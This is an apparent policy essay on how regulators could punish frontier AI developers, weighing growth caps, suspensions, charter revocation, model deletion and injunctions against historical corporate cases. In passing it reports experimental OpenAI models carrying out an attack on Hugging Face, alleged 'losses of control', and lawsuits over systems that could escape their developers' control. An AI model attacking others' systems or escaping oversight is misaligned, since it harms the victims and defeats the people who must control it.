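The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. It let the company restart the reactors only after the company had retrained its operators and reorganized its management. The company's president resigned and its chairman retired early.

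The commission also fined Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million. The plant's co-owners sued over the electricity they lost during the shutdown, and the company settled with them for about $131 million, more than 100 times the fine.

The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets after employees had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The cap let the bank keep its existing business and cost it almost nothing at first, but the cost built up as its competitors grew. JPMorgan Chase's assets increased by more than half between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo's stayed roughly level.

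The cap gave the bank a strong reason to improve, but the bank still took more than seven years to satisfy the Federal Reserve that it had fixed its management and risk controls. In 2022, while the cap was in place, it agreed to pay $3.7 billion over its treatment of customers with car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, although much of that misconduct predated the cap.

TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Its regulator also capped the bank's assets and can make it shrink them by up to 7% if it misses its deadlines for fixing its controls.

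A growth limit costs a company nothing while other problems keep it from growing. After the panel blowout of January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration limited Boeing to 38 aircraft a month, but production problems and a strike kept output below that level until the spring of 2025. After that, four more aircraft a month, at roughly $50 million each, would have brought in another $200 million a month, so in about five weeks the limit cost Boeing as much in revenue as its latest criminal fine.

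A growth limit would affect a frontier developer almost immediately. If a regulator had capped Anthropic's quarterly revenue at its level in the third quarter of 2025, the company would have lost $15.5 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026. A regulator could limit the computing power that a developer uses for new models, or the number of new customers it accepts. Existing customers would keep their service, so a growth limit would harm them less than withdrawing a model.

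The nuclear, banking and aviation regulators could send inspectors to check whether the company had changed. Regulators of frontier AI have few people who could do this. In the AI cases so far, regulators mostly asked for changes that outsiders could observe or test, such as a privacy notice or a block on one technique. This helps explain why the orders ended within weeks. It would take far longer to verify that a developer had rebuilt its safety management. If models are replaced every six months, an order as long as the Peach Bottom shutdown would last through four generations of models, and the developer might have lost its business by the time it ended.

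### What a suspension doesn't stop

An order to withdraw a model from sale usually leaves the developer free to use it internally. The Hugging Face attack came from experimental models that OpenAI was testing, so an order against OpenAI's public products wouldn't have prevented the attack. The developer can also keep training a successor, so it loses revenue during the suspension but may have a more capable model by the end.

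The Fable order applied partly inside the company, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such controls can exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem. A better order would stop risky internal uses but allow safety work. The regulator would then need to know what the developer does with its models, and companies disclose little about that.

Suspension also fails once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe how developers could restrict a dangerous model after release, but concede that such restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the Fable demonstration, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. The Commerce Department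 could do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded. A suspension power therefore works best on companies that keep control of their models, and it could give developers a reason to publish their weights to avoid suspension.

Even when the developer complies, some users get around the block. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries during the ChatGPT block. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

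### What customers lose

Legion LegalTech told the court that losing Fable had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models for safety, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

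Legion's claim may be exaggerated, since Anthropic's older models remained available and the new ones were only three days old. An order that covered all of a developer's models would do much more damage, especially if hospitals or power companies relied on them. The more a product matters to its customers, the more its developer loses by a suspension, and the harder it is for a regulator to order one. In April 2020, when small businesses needed emergency loans, the Federal Reserve relaxed Wells Fargo's cap so that the bank could make them.

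A regulator can reduce the harm a suspension causes by restricting a model without shutting it down completely. O'Brien and colleagues list several ways to do this: blocking particular users, limiting how many outputs a model can produce in an hour, removing features and prohibiting high-stakes uses. In one of their scenarios, a developer cuts how many requests customers can make, but exempts emergency services and others it has approved in advance. They also recommend that developers arrange backup systems for customers before anything goes wrong. A legislature could require these backups, which would make a suspension less harmful and therefore a more believable threat.

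### When officials choose the target

A regulator that can suspend a product can use that power against a company for political reasons. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when it received the Fable order. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to models with comparable abilities.

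This doesn't prove that the motive was political. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it imagines a president who secretly gives one political party early access to a new model, or who holds back one company's model while a competitor his family has invested in releases its own. Without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell such a decision from a real safety measure.

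Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for those criteria on June 18. In the same letter, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A company can't obey a rule in advance if it doesn't know the rule. Two critics of the order, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, warned that unexplained orders would make companies delay new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. A developer waiting for political approval isn't necessarily making its model safer, though some people who worry about AI would welcome a delay.

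Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to write such a power into law. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

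These protections are hard to design because the regulator sometimes can't wait for a hearing, for example if a model is helping someone attack a power grid. But a company may lose customers to a rival before it wins its appeal against a suspension, whereas it would get the money back if it won an appeal against a fine. A statute could let the regulator act at once but make the order expire after, say, ten days unless a judge had reviewed the evidence and extended it. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend the Fable order in court by June 22, eight days before it withdrew the controls.

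## Dissolving a company

Dissolution, unlike suspension, permanently ends a company's business. A court or its appointee sells what the company owns, pays its debts and closes it. Because the frontier AI laws don't provide for dissolution, a state that wanted to dissolve a developer would have to use older laws on corporations, charities and crime.

### Who can end a company, and on what grounds

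A corporation exists because a state granted it a charter. Free Speech For People, a group that wants states to revoke charters more often, points out that a charter brings privileges such as limited liability, and that nearly every state makes it conditional on good behavior. Other laws can end a company without revoking its charter, by taking away a permission it needs to do business.

| Route | Test | Who acts | Frontier developers it covers |
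|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a Delaware charter | Abuse, misuse or nonuse of corporate powers | Delaware's attorney general, in the Court of Chancery | OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Delaware corporations |
| Dissolving a California corporation | Serious offense against corporation law, fraudulent abuse of corporate powers, a violation that another law punishes with forfeiture, or five years of unpaid state tax | California's attorney general, in court | Only those incorporated in California, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic |
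| Terminating a bank's charter | Conviction for money laundering | Federal bank regulator, after a hearing | None |
| Barring a company from its trade | Conviction that disqualifies it from work needing official permission | The agency that regulates the trade | None, because developers don't hold licenses |

Delaware law lets the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, appoint trustees or receivers to wind up a corporation that has lost its charter (FindLaw). Only the attorney general can bring a case to revoke a charter, according to the 1954 ruling *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (Justia). Victims of an AI accident could sue the developer for damages but couldn't ask a judge to revoke its charter.

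The statute doesn't define abuse. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes revocation as a rare remedy for organizations whose crimes are "severe and continual." A developer that reported one incident late would be in no danger of dissolution. Delaware would have a much better case against one whose managers knowingly let its agents keep breaking into other companies' systems.

California gives a company more chance to avoid dissolution. Under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 1801*, if the company can correct the problem, the attorney general must give it 30 days' notice before suing. The judge can also order partial relief instead of dissolution. But the section applies only to corporations formed in California. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 1508* covers companies from other states and mentions dissolution, but it deals with matters such as shareholder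 meetings and company records, not safety.

Under a 1992 rule, when a national bank is convicted of money laundering, its regulator must open a hearing on whether to terminate the bank's charter. The regulator considers whether senior managers knew about the crime, how far the bank cooperated, and whether local people would lose banking services. No large bank is known to have lost its charter this way, and TD Bank kept its charter after its guilty plea in 2024.

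### Clubs, a website and the NRA

States have mostly used their power to revoke charters against organizations that were small or had already failed. In 1958, Delaware's attorney general tried to revoke the charter of the Fifth Ward Republican Club. In 1890, Nebraska dissolved a company that belonged to a distillery trust, according to Open Casebook. In 2018, a Delaware judge canceled the registrations of the companies behind Backpage, a website that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. But federal agents had seized the site seven months earlier, so the companies had already lost their business.

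New York tried to dissolve a far larger organization in August 2020, when Attorney General Letitia James sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group that the state had chartered in 1871. She alleged that its leaders had cost it more than $64 million in three years, partly by spending its money on themselves. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in January 2021 and announced that it would move to Texas. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the filing, finding that the group was trying to escape the lawsuit.

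In March 2022, Justice Joel Cohen rejected New York's request to dissolve the NRA but let the rest of the case continue. He reasoned that the state had described harm to the NRA's members and donors, rather than the kind of harm to the public that could justify a "corporate death penalty." He also said that less drastic remedies were available and that closing the group could interfere with its members' freedom of speech. In 2024, a jury found the NRA's longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, liable for more than $4 million, and Cohen barred him from holding office in the group for ten years.

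A state suing a dangerous AI developer could more easily answer Cohen's first objection, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease harms the public. It would still have to explain why a judge shouldn't order safer testing or replace the managers rather than dissolve the company. A developer could also try to leave Delaware before a lawsuit began. Leaving usually requires a shareholder vote, not a bankruptcy.

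### How a $500,000 fine ended Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents as investigators approached. The firm negotiated with the Justice Department over a guilty plea. When the talks failed, prosecutors charged it with one count of obstruction of justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*).

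A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in June 2002. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, federal rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies, and Andersen closed in the United States by August. The judge later fined it $500,000, or about half an hour of its worldwide revenue. The fine mattered little because Andersen needed official permission and its clients' trust to stay in business, and hundreds of clients had left before the verdict.

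The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, had collapsed almost three years earlier.

Cato argues that prosecutors went too far against Arthur Andersen, though it has little sympathy for the partners who missed Enron's fraud. *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* applies the usual arguments for and against executing people to the case, and concludes that ending the firm was justified. Andersen did have a record, having paid $7 million in 2001 to settle claims over its audits of another client, Waste Management. But a penalty that can't be undone is hard to defend when the conviction was faulty.

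Unlike Andersen, a frontier developer convicted today could legally keep releasing models, although it could lose government contracts. Under a licensing system, a regulator with the power to revoke licenses permanently could end a developer's main business without dissolving the company.

### Convicted companies that survived

Many lawyers concluded from Arthur Andersen's collapse that any conviction could destroy a large company. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) tested this belief using a database of convicted organizations compiled by the law professor Brandon Garrett. He identified 54 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found that none had failed because of the conviction. He argued that the Justice Department should prosecute more companies and reserve deferred prosecution agreements for extraordinary cases.

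The study is good evidence that conviction doesn't usually destroy a company, but it can't rule out an occasional collapse. With no failures among 54 companies, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, a 5% chance of collapse would be an expected loss of $75 billion.

The sample also probably understates the danger. Instead of seeking convictions, prosecutors may have offered agreements to the companies most likely to collapse. They can also accept a guilty plea from a subsidiary so that the parent keeps its licenses and government business. Andersen wasn't in the sample because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares. Most public companies can keep selling their products after a conviction, but an auditor can't if regulators stop accepting its audits.

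### BCCI and Purdue Pharma

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which operated in about 70 countries, also survived its first conviction. In 1990 it pleaded guilty to laundering drug money and gave up about $15 million. Regulators in several countries closed it together in July 1991, after an audit for the Bank of England revealed enormous fraud. Roughly a million depositors lost access to their money. Liquidators recovered most of it, but this took about 20 years. Congress passed the law on terminating bank charters the year after BCCI closed.

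Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had even longer to change. In 2007, an affiliate called Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the drug's risk of addiction, and the affiliate and three executives paid more than $600 million. Purdue Pharma itself was not convicted, so it could keep supplying patients in federal health programs. Over the next decade, the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, withdrew about $11 billion from the company.

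Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits, and pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2020. The Supreme Court rejected its first bankruptcy plan in 2024 because it would have shielded the Sacklers from lawsuits without the consent of everyone who might sue them. In November 2025, a judge approved a $7.4 billion replacement, funded mostly by the family. The plan ends Purdue and moves its business to Knoa Pharma, a new company with a public purpose, which would continue to make opioid painkillers.

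Neither company ended because of its first guilty plea. Regulators closed BCCI the next year over a much larger fraud, and lawsuits drove Purdue into bankruptcy 12 years after its affiliate's plea. The Sacklers' withdrawals also show that owners can protect themselves from a slow dissolution by taking money out while the company is still open. Purdue's drug stayed on the market after the company ended because patients with severe pain still needed it.

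### The case for ending companies more often

The law professors Mary Kreiner Ramirez and Steven Ramirez made the fullest argument for such penalties in their 2017 book *The Case for the Corporate Death Penalty*. They wrote about the large banks that settled fraud claims after the 2008 financial crisis. Shareholders, many of whom had done nothing wrong, bore the fines, while senior executives escaped criminal responsibility. They argue that the government should have prosecuted the executives and broken up the banks, and that because it did neither, powerful people learned that they could break the law safely.

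Mary Kreiner Ramirez called for a corporate death penalty in an earlier article, *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, which opens with the killer robot from *The Terminator*. She compares the corporation to the robot, as a machine that people must contain.

The complaint about fines is strong, since a fine often leaves the same managers in charge of the same business. Dissolution removes the managers' positions and disbands the organization that kept offending. But it also harms employees and customers, and it harms innocent shareholders at least as much as a fine does. Breaking up the company is milder because the parts stay in business, though it wouldn't necessarily make any of them safer.

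Dissolving a company works best when the danger comes from the organization itself, as when a sales department rewards fraud. Much of the danger from frontier AI comes from the model, which could do the same damage if another company had it.

### What OpenAI's charity adds

The Delaware nonprofit that founded OpenAI in 2015, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit public benefit corporation.

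Attorneys general have much more power over charities than over ordinary businesses. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Attorney General, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

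Both officials used these powers when OpenAI restructured in 2025. It had first proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after they intervened. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI accepted several conditions in return for California not objecting to the new structure:

- The foundation appoints the business's directors and can remove them.
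- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A foundation committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission.
- The business needs the foundation's written approval to liquidate or to sell material assets.

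Disputes over the agreement go to a San Francisco court, so California could ask a judge to enforce OpenAI's promises without proving that the company deserves to lose its charter.

A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). It cited the 1990s, when state regulators required nonprofit health providers that became businesses to fund new charitable foundations. OpenAI (2025) replied that it was complying with the law and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts."

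Transferring the foundation's controlling shares to another charity would be a serious threat to OpenAI's leaders, who could lose their jobs, but customers would keep their service and most employees would keep working. For a regulator that distrusts a developer's managers, this is a better remedy than dissolution. The new charity would still have to run the business well, and investors would fight the transfer in court.

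So far, critics doubt that the agreement has changed much. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) notes that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also on the business's board. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding another separate director. Delaware has since subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

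Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Delaware lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue if directors neglect the company's public purpose, but not members of the public. These charity powers therefore apply to OpenAI but not to its main rivals.

### What a buyer could take over

A state would first have to decide which company to dissolve. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), in a lawsuit over ChatGPT's safety, names five OpenAI entities. It alleges that one of them, OpenAI Holdings, LLC, owns the core intellectual property. If Delaware revoked only the charter of OpenAI Group PBC, its subsidiary OpenAI Holdings would still exist, and a receiver could sell it.

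Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a dissolved corporation continues for at least three years so that it can sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what remains to stockholders, but it may not continue its old business. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and a receiver normally tries to get the best price. A court that dissolved a developer for recklessness could therefore approve the sale of its most dangerous model to the highest bidder, unless it also issued orders to prevent this.

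The sale also affects how much dissolution punishes the owners. If shareholders hold a company worth V and receive S from the sale after debts, they lose

V − S

Suppose a court dissolves a developer worth $1.5 trillion, and a rival pays enough for its assets to leave shareholders $1.2 trillion. The shareholders lose $300 billion, a fifth of what they had, so they could remain rich after the company is gone. If the court also orders the model weights destroyed, shareholders recover far less and the penalty grows.

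The effect of dissolution on public safety depends on who takes over the developer's work. Suppose the developer had a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and that buyers and former employees resume 80% of its work. If they are just as careful as the developer was, the risk falls only to 1.6%. If they are careful enough to halve the risk of the same work, it falls to 0.8%. If they are less careful, dissolution could make an accident more likely.

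Employees of a dissolved company could regroup quickly. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and the board reinstated him within days. California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Andersen's partners also found new jobs, many at the four remaining large accounting firms, and one group founded a tax firm that now uses the Andersen name.

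The weights can move even faster than the people. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If someone copies the weights before the receiver takes control, dissolving the company won't recover the copy.

A judge could address some of these problems with an order that required approval of any buyer, required the deletion of particular weights, or barred certain managers from running another developer. A coalition of state attorneys general has already asked for conditions to protect children in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

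### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy algorithms but let them stay in business. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled people about its use of facial recognition and had kept photos after users closed their accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had illegally collected from children, and paid $1.5 million. Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, accepted a similar order in 2023 over a facial-recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

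Deleting a model destroys the asset that makes a frontier developer dangerous, whereas dissolving the company might only transfer it to a buyer. Deletion also takes away what the developer gained. A company that spent $1 billion training a model would lose that investment and the model's future sales, but its customers could switch to older models.

The FTC's cases involved much smaller systems, and most ended in settlements. The companies had misused people's data or images, while a frontier model can be dangerous even if its developer obtained the training data lawfully. California would have to persuade a judge that a broken safety promise also justified deletion. The developer could then train a replacement, and the regulator would have to verify that no backup survived. Deletion, like suspension, would not affect weights that had already been published.

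### The suit to halt frontier development

Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which California also cites in its suit against OpenAI.

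Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own words, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs treat this judgment-proof problem as a reason to stop the activity rather than fine the companies. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the complaint calls unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

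The plaintiffs want an injunction, which prohibits conduct and leaves the company in place, rather than dissolution, which ends the company but leaves others free to do the same thing.

| Order | What happens to the company | What happens to its models | Can a court undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolution | It closes | A receiver can sell them unless the court forbids it | Rarely, once the assets and staff have gone |
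| Deletion | It stays open | It destroys the models named in the order | No, except by letting it retrain them |
| Injunction against new models | It stays open | It keeps selling existing ones | Yes, though lost customers may not return |

If a developer disobeys an injunction, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines that rise until it complies. The judge can also relax the order once the developer has better safeguards. But a long injunction could harm a developer almost as much as dissolution would, because competitors outside the lawsuit, including those in China, would keep releasing new models.

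Suing five companies together at least keeps each from losing ground to the other four. A court order would also let them slow down together without making an agreement that might be illegal. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit accuses several of the same developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

The nonprofits face more obstacles than a state would. Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. These groups say they diverted resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. They must then convince a judge that developing frontier models is unlawful or unfair in itself, even though California's legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate it rather than ban it. A narrower order against particular tests or releases would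 be easier to justify.

States have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight more states sued the company in October. They want penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, but the request may have had little to do with the pause, because the Hugging Face attack had already given OpenAI a reason to stop.

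## When a threat to end a company is believed

American courts have rarely dissolved a large company, but a threat of dissolution can change a company's behavior without being carried out, as long as the company thinks the state might do it. The same is true of other kinds of termination, meaning any sanction that permanently ends a company's main business, such as losing a license for good.

### The company's choice and the government's

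Suppose a developer gains g by breaking a rule. Let p be the chance that the state discovers and proves the violation, c the chance that it then ends the company, and V the company's value to its owners. A developer that cares only about money will obey when

g < p × c × V

The table applies this to a developer worth $1.5 trillion. As in the earlier example, it gains $5.8 million by skipping a three-week test if its customers would have waited, and $115 million if they wouldn't.

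| Chance that the violation ends the company (p × c) | Expected loss | Outweighs $5.8 million? | Outweighs $115 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $150 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $15 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1 million | $1.5 million | No | No |
| Zero | Nothing | No | No |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of termination has a higher expected cost for this developer than certain payment of the EU's maximum fine, $1.2 billion. Even a 1 in 1 million chance has a higher expected cost than California's maximum fine for one violation.

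In practice, the chance of termination would have to be somewhat higher. If shareholders recover four-fifths of the company's value when a court sells its assets, the chance has to be five times as high to deter them equally. Managers also have their own interests, so the manager in the earlier example, who had a $1 million bonus at stake and owned 0.05% of the shares, would have to see a chance of about 1 in 700 before her shareholding alone deterred her. That chance is still small, but if it is zero, the expected loss is zero however much the company is worth.

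The value of c depends on a choice the government makes after the violation. It will end the company only if

K < B

where K is what ending the company would cost the government at that moment, and B is what backing down would cost it. K includes interrupted services, lost jobs and angry investors. B includes the danger of leaving the company in business, and the violations other companies will commit once they have seen the government give way.

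Suppose that closing the developer would cost $200 billion and backing down would cost $60 billion. The government would then back down. A developer that can estimate those costs knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it, even though it has $1.5 trillion to lose. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Before a violation, officials want everyone to believe that they will close any company that crosses a certain line. After a violation, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out would only add to the damage.

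A company rarely knows K and B exactly, so c is seldom zero. A disaster that killed thousands of people would greatly raise B. Closing a small developer would do little harm because few people depend on it. The threat is therefore weakest against the largest developers before anything has gone badly wrong, which is when a safety law most depends on it.

### HSBC and the fear of a financial disaster

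In December 2012, the British bank HSBC admitted that it had broken US laws on money laundering and sanctions. Mexico's Sinaloa cartel and Colombia's Norte del Valle cartel had laundered $881 million through the bank, according to IBTimes UK. HSBC could have lost its US banking charter if convicted, but prosecutors instead gave it a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, and it paid about $1.92 billion.

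*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, gives the most detailed account of that decision and draws on internal Treasury records. By September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting HSBC. The department's leaders overruled it, citing concerns that a prosecution "could result in a global financial disaster", according to the report as quoted in Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*. The staff worked for the administration's political opponents, and the full committee never adopted their report, but the records came from the administration.

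Prosecutors had asked the Treasury how a criminal case might affect the financial system. A Treasury official later testified that the department had told prosecutors it couldn't offer "any meaningful assessment". In the model's terms, the government let HSBC avoid a conviction because it feared that K was enormous, although the Treasury couldn't estimate it.

Attorney General Eric Holder gave HSBC until November 14 to accept a "take-it-or-leave-it" offer, but the staff found that the bank appeared to have won significant changes to the terms in the weeks after the deadline.

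In March 2013, Holder told a Senate committee that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". Critics took this as an explanation of the HSBC case, although American Banker's *Transcript* shows that he said twice that he wasn't talking about HSBC. The staff report's quotation omits both statements. In May he retreated, telling lawmakers that no bank was above the law (Breslow, 2013). But other banks had already heard the country's chief prosecutor say that size made prosecution harder, and a later denial couldn't fully undo that.

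Holder also said in March that prosecuting the individuals responsible deters more than prosecuting the company. Under the model, one reason to agree with him is that imprisoning an executive doesn't close a bank, so the government can carry out that threat with little harm to anyone else.

### Pfizer's subsidiary

A company can also arrange for the fatal penalty to fall on a part of itself that it can do without. In 2009, the drugmaker Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over its illegal promotion of several drugs, which the Justice Department called the largest health care fraud settlement in its history. Pfizer said $1.3 billion of this was a criminal penalty over the painkiller Bextra. A subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company, Inc., entered the guilty plea.

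A conviction can lead the government to exclude a drug company from federal health programs such as Medicare, and few large drugmakers could survive that. But BioSpace reported that Pharmacia & Upjohn had already been permanently excluded from all such programs in 2007, when it was also fined $19.68 million after a separate conviction over inflated payments to another company. It had little left to lose by pleading guilty again, and Pfizer kept selling to the programs.

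A frontier developer could put a risky project in a subsidiary and let the subsidiary take the blame. A law that threatens termination would have to cover whichever companies in the group control the model weights and direct the research.

### When a harsher penalty deters less

A government that is willing to end companies can still weaken deterrence by threatening to do so too often, because courts may demand more proof when the penalty is severe. Andreoni's *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) showed that when courts convict only if there is no reasonable doubt about guilt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offense may therefore encourage crime. For example, if a court convicted half of guilty companies when the fine was $100 million but only 4% when it was $1 billion, the higher fine would lower the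 expected penalty from $50 million to $40 million.

Termination would have to be very unlikely for the threat of it to deter less than a fine. A 50% chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, termination would deter less than that fine only if its probability were below 1 in 3 million. Cautious judges alone probably wouldn't reduce the probability that far, but prosecutors who never bring the case would. Most routes to dissolution are civil, so the state doesn't have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Judges may still hesitate for other reasons, as did the judge who refused to dissolve the National Rifle Association.

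Another difficulty is that a company already facing the maximum penalty has no reason to stop. The economist George Stigler made this point in 1970 with the example of a thief who will lose his hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. Garvie and Keeler (1994) explain that Stigler wanted larger fines for more severe offenses to preserve marginal deterrence, the added penalty an offender faces for making an offense worse.

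The threat of termination deters each additional violation less than the one before, because the state can end a company only once. Suppose each violation independently has a 20% chance of leading to termination. The first violation raises the company's risk from zero to 20%, but the second adds only 16 percentage points. If the company already puts its risk of termination at 90%, another violation adds just two points. Fines don't have this weakness as long as the company can pay, because it can owe a separate fine for each violation.

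A developer that expects to lose everything might take bigger risks. It could rush out a powerful model, hoping to become too valuable to close, or pay out money to its owners, as Purdue Pharma did. To prevent this, a law could reserve termination for the worst violations and promise a lesser penalty to a company that stops its violations and cooperates.

### Why a developer might hide an incident

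Fear of termination can also stop a developer from telling a regulator that something has gone wrong. Let r be the chance that an honest report leads to termination. If the developer stays silent, let d be the chance that someone discovers the incident anyway, and s the chance that the state then ends the company. Leaving other penalties aside, the developer will report when

r < d × s

A company that is shut down loses the same amount whether it reported an incident or hid it, so its value doesn't affect which choice is safer. Suppose outsiders discover one in ten hidden incidents. If the state ends half of the companies caught hiding one, reporting is safer as long as r, the chance that the state ends a company that reports, is below 5%. If the state ends only one in 50 of those caught, r has to be below 0.2%.

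Small risks also add up for a developer that reports often. If a developer reported 80 losses of control, about as many as California alleges at OpenAI, and each report carried a 0.1% chance of termination, the combined chance would be 7.7%. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, that is an expected loss of $115 billion. Employees would also have reasons to stay silent, because a report could make their colleagues lose their jobs and make their own shares worthless.

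To fix this, a regulator has to make honest reporting safer. Threatening to punish concealment with something worse than termination won't work. US aviation makes reporting safer by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

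An AI law could similarly promise that a prompt and truthful report would never be grounds for ending the company. A reckless developer could then protect itself by reporting everything, so the promise should still leave the regulator free to fine the developer or suspend the dangerous work.

### What it would cost to end a frontier developer

Ending a frontier developer would disrupt the public agencies and businesses that use its models, but how much depends on the work they use them for. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how agencies responded when President Trump told them on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government's personnel office blocked access to the company's Claude models immediately, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The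 Pentagon gave itself 180 days. Apparently, office workers can switch models in days, but a military system built and tested around one model takes much longer to change.

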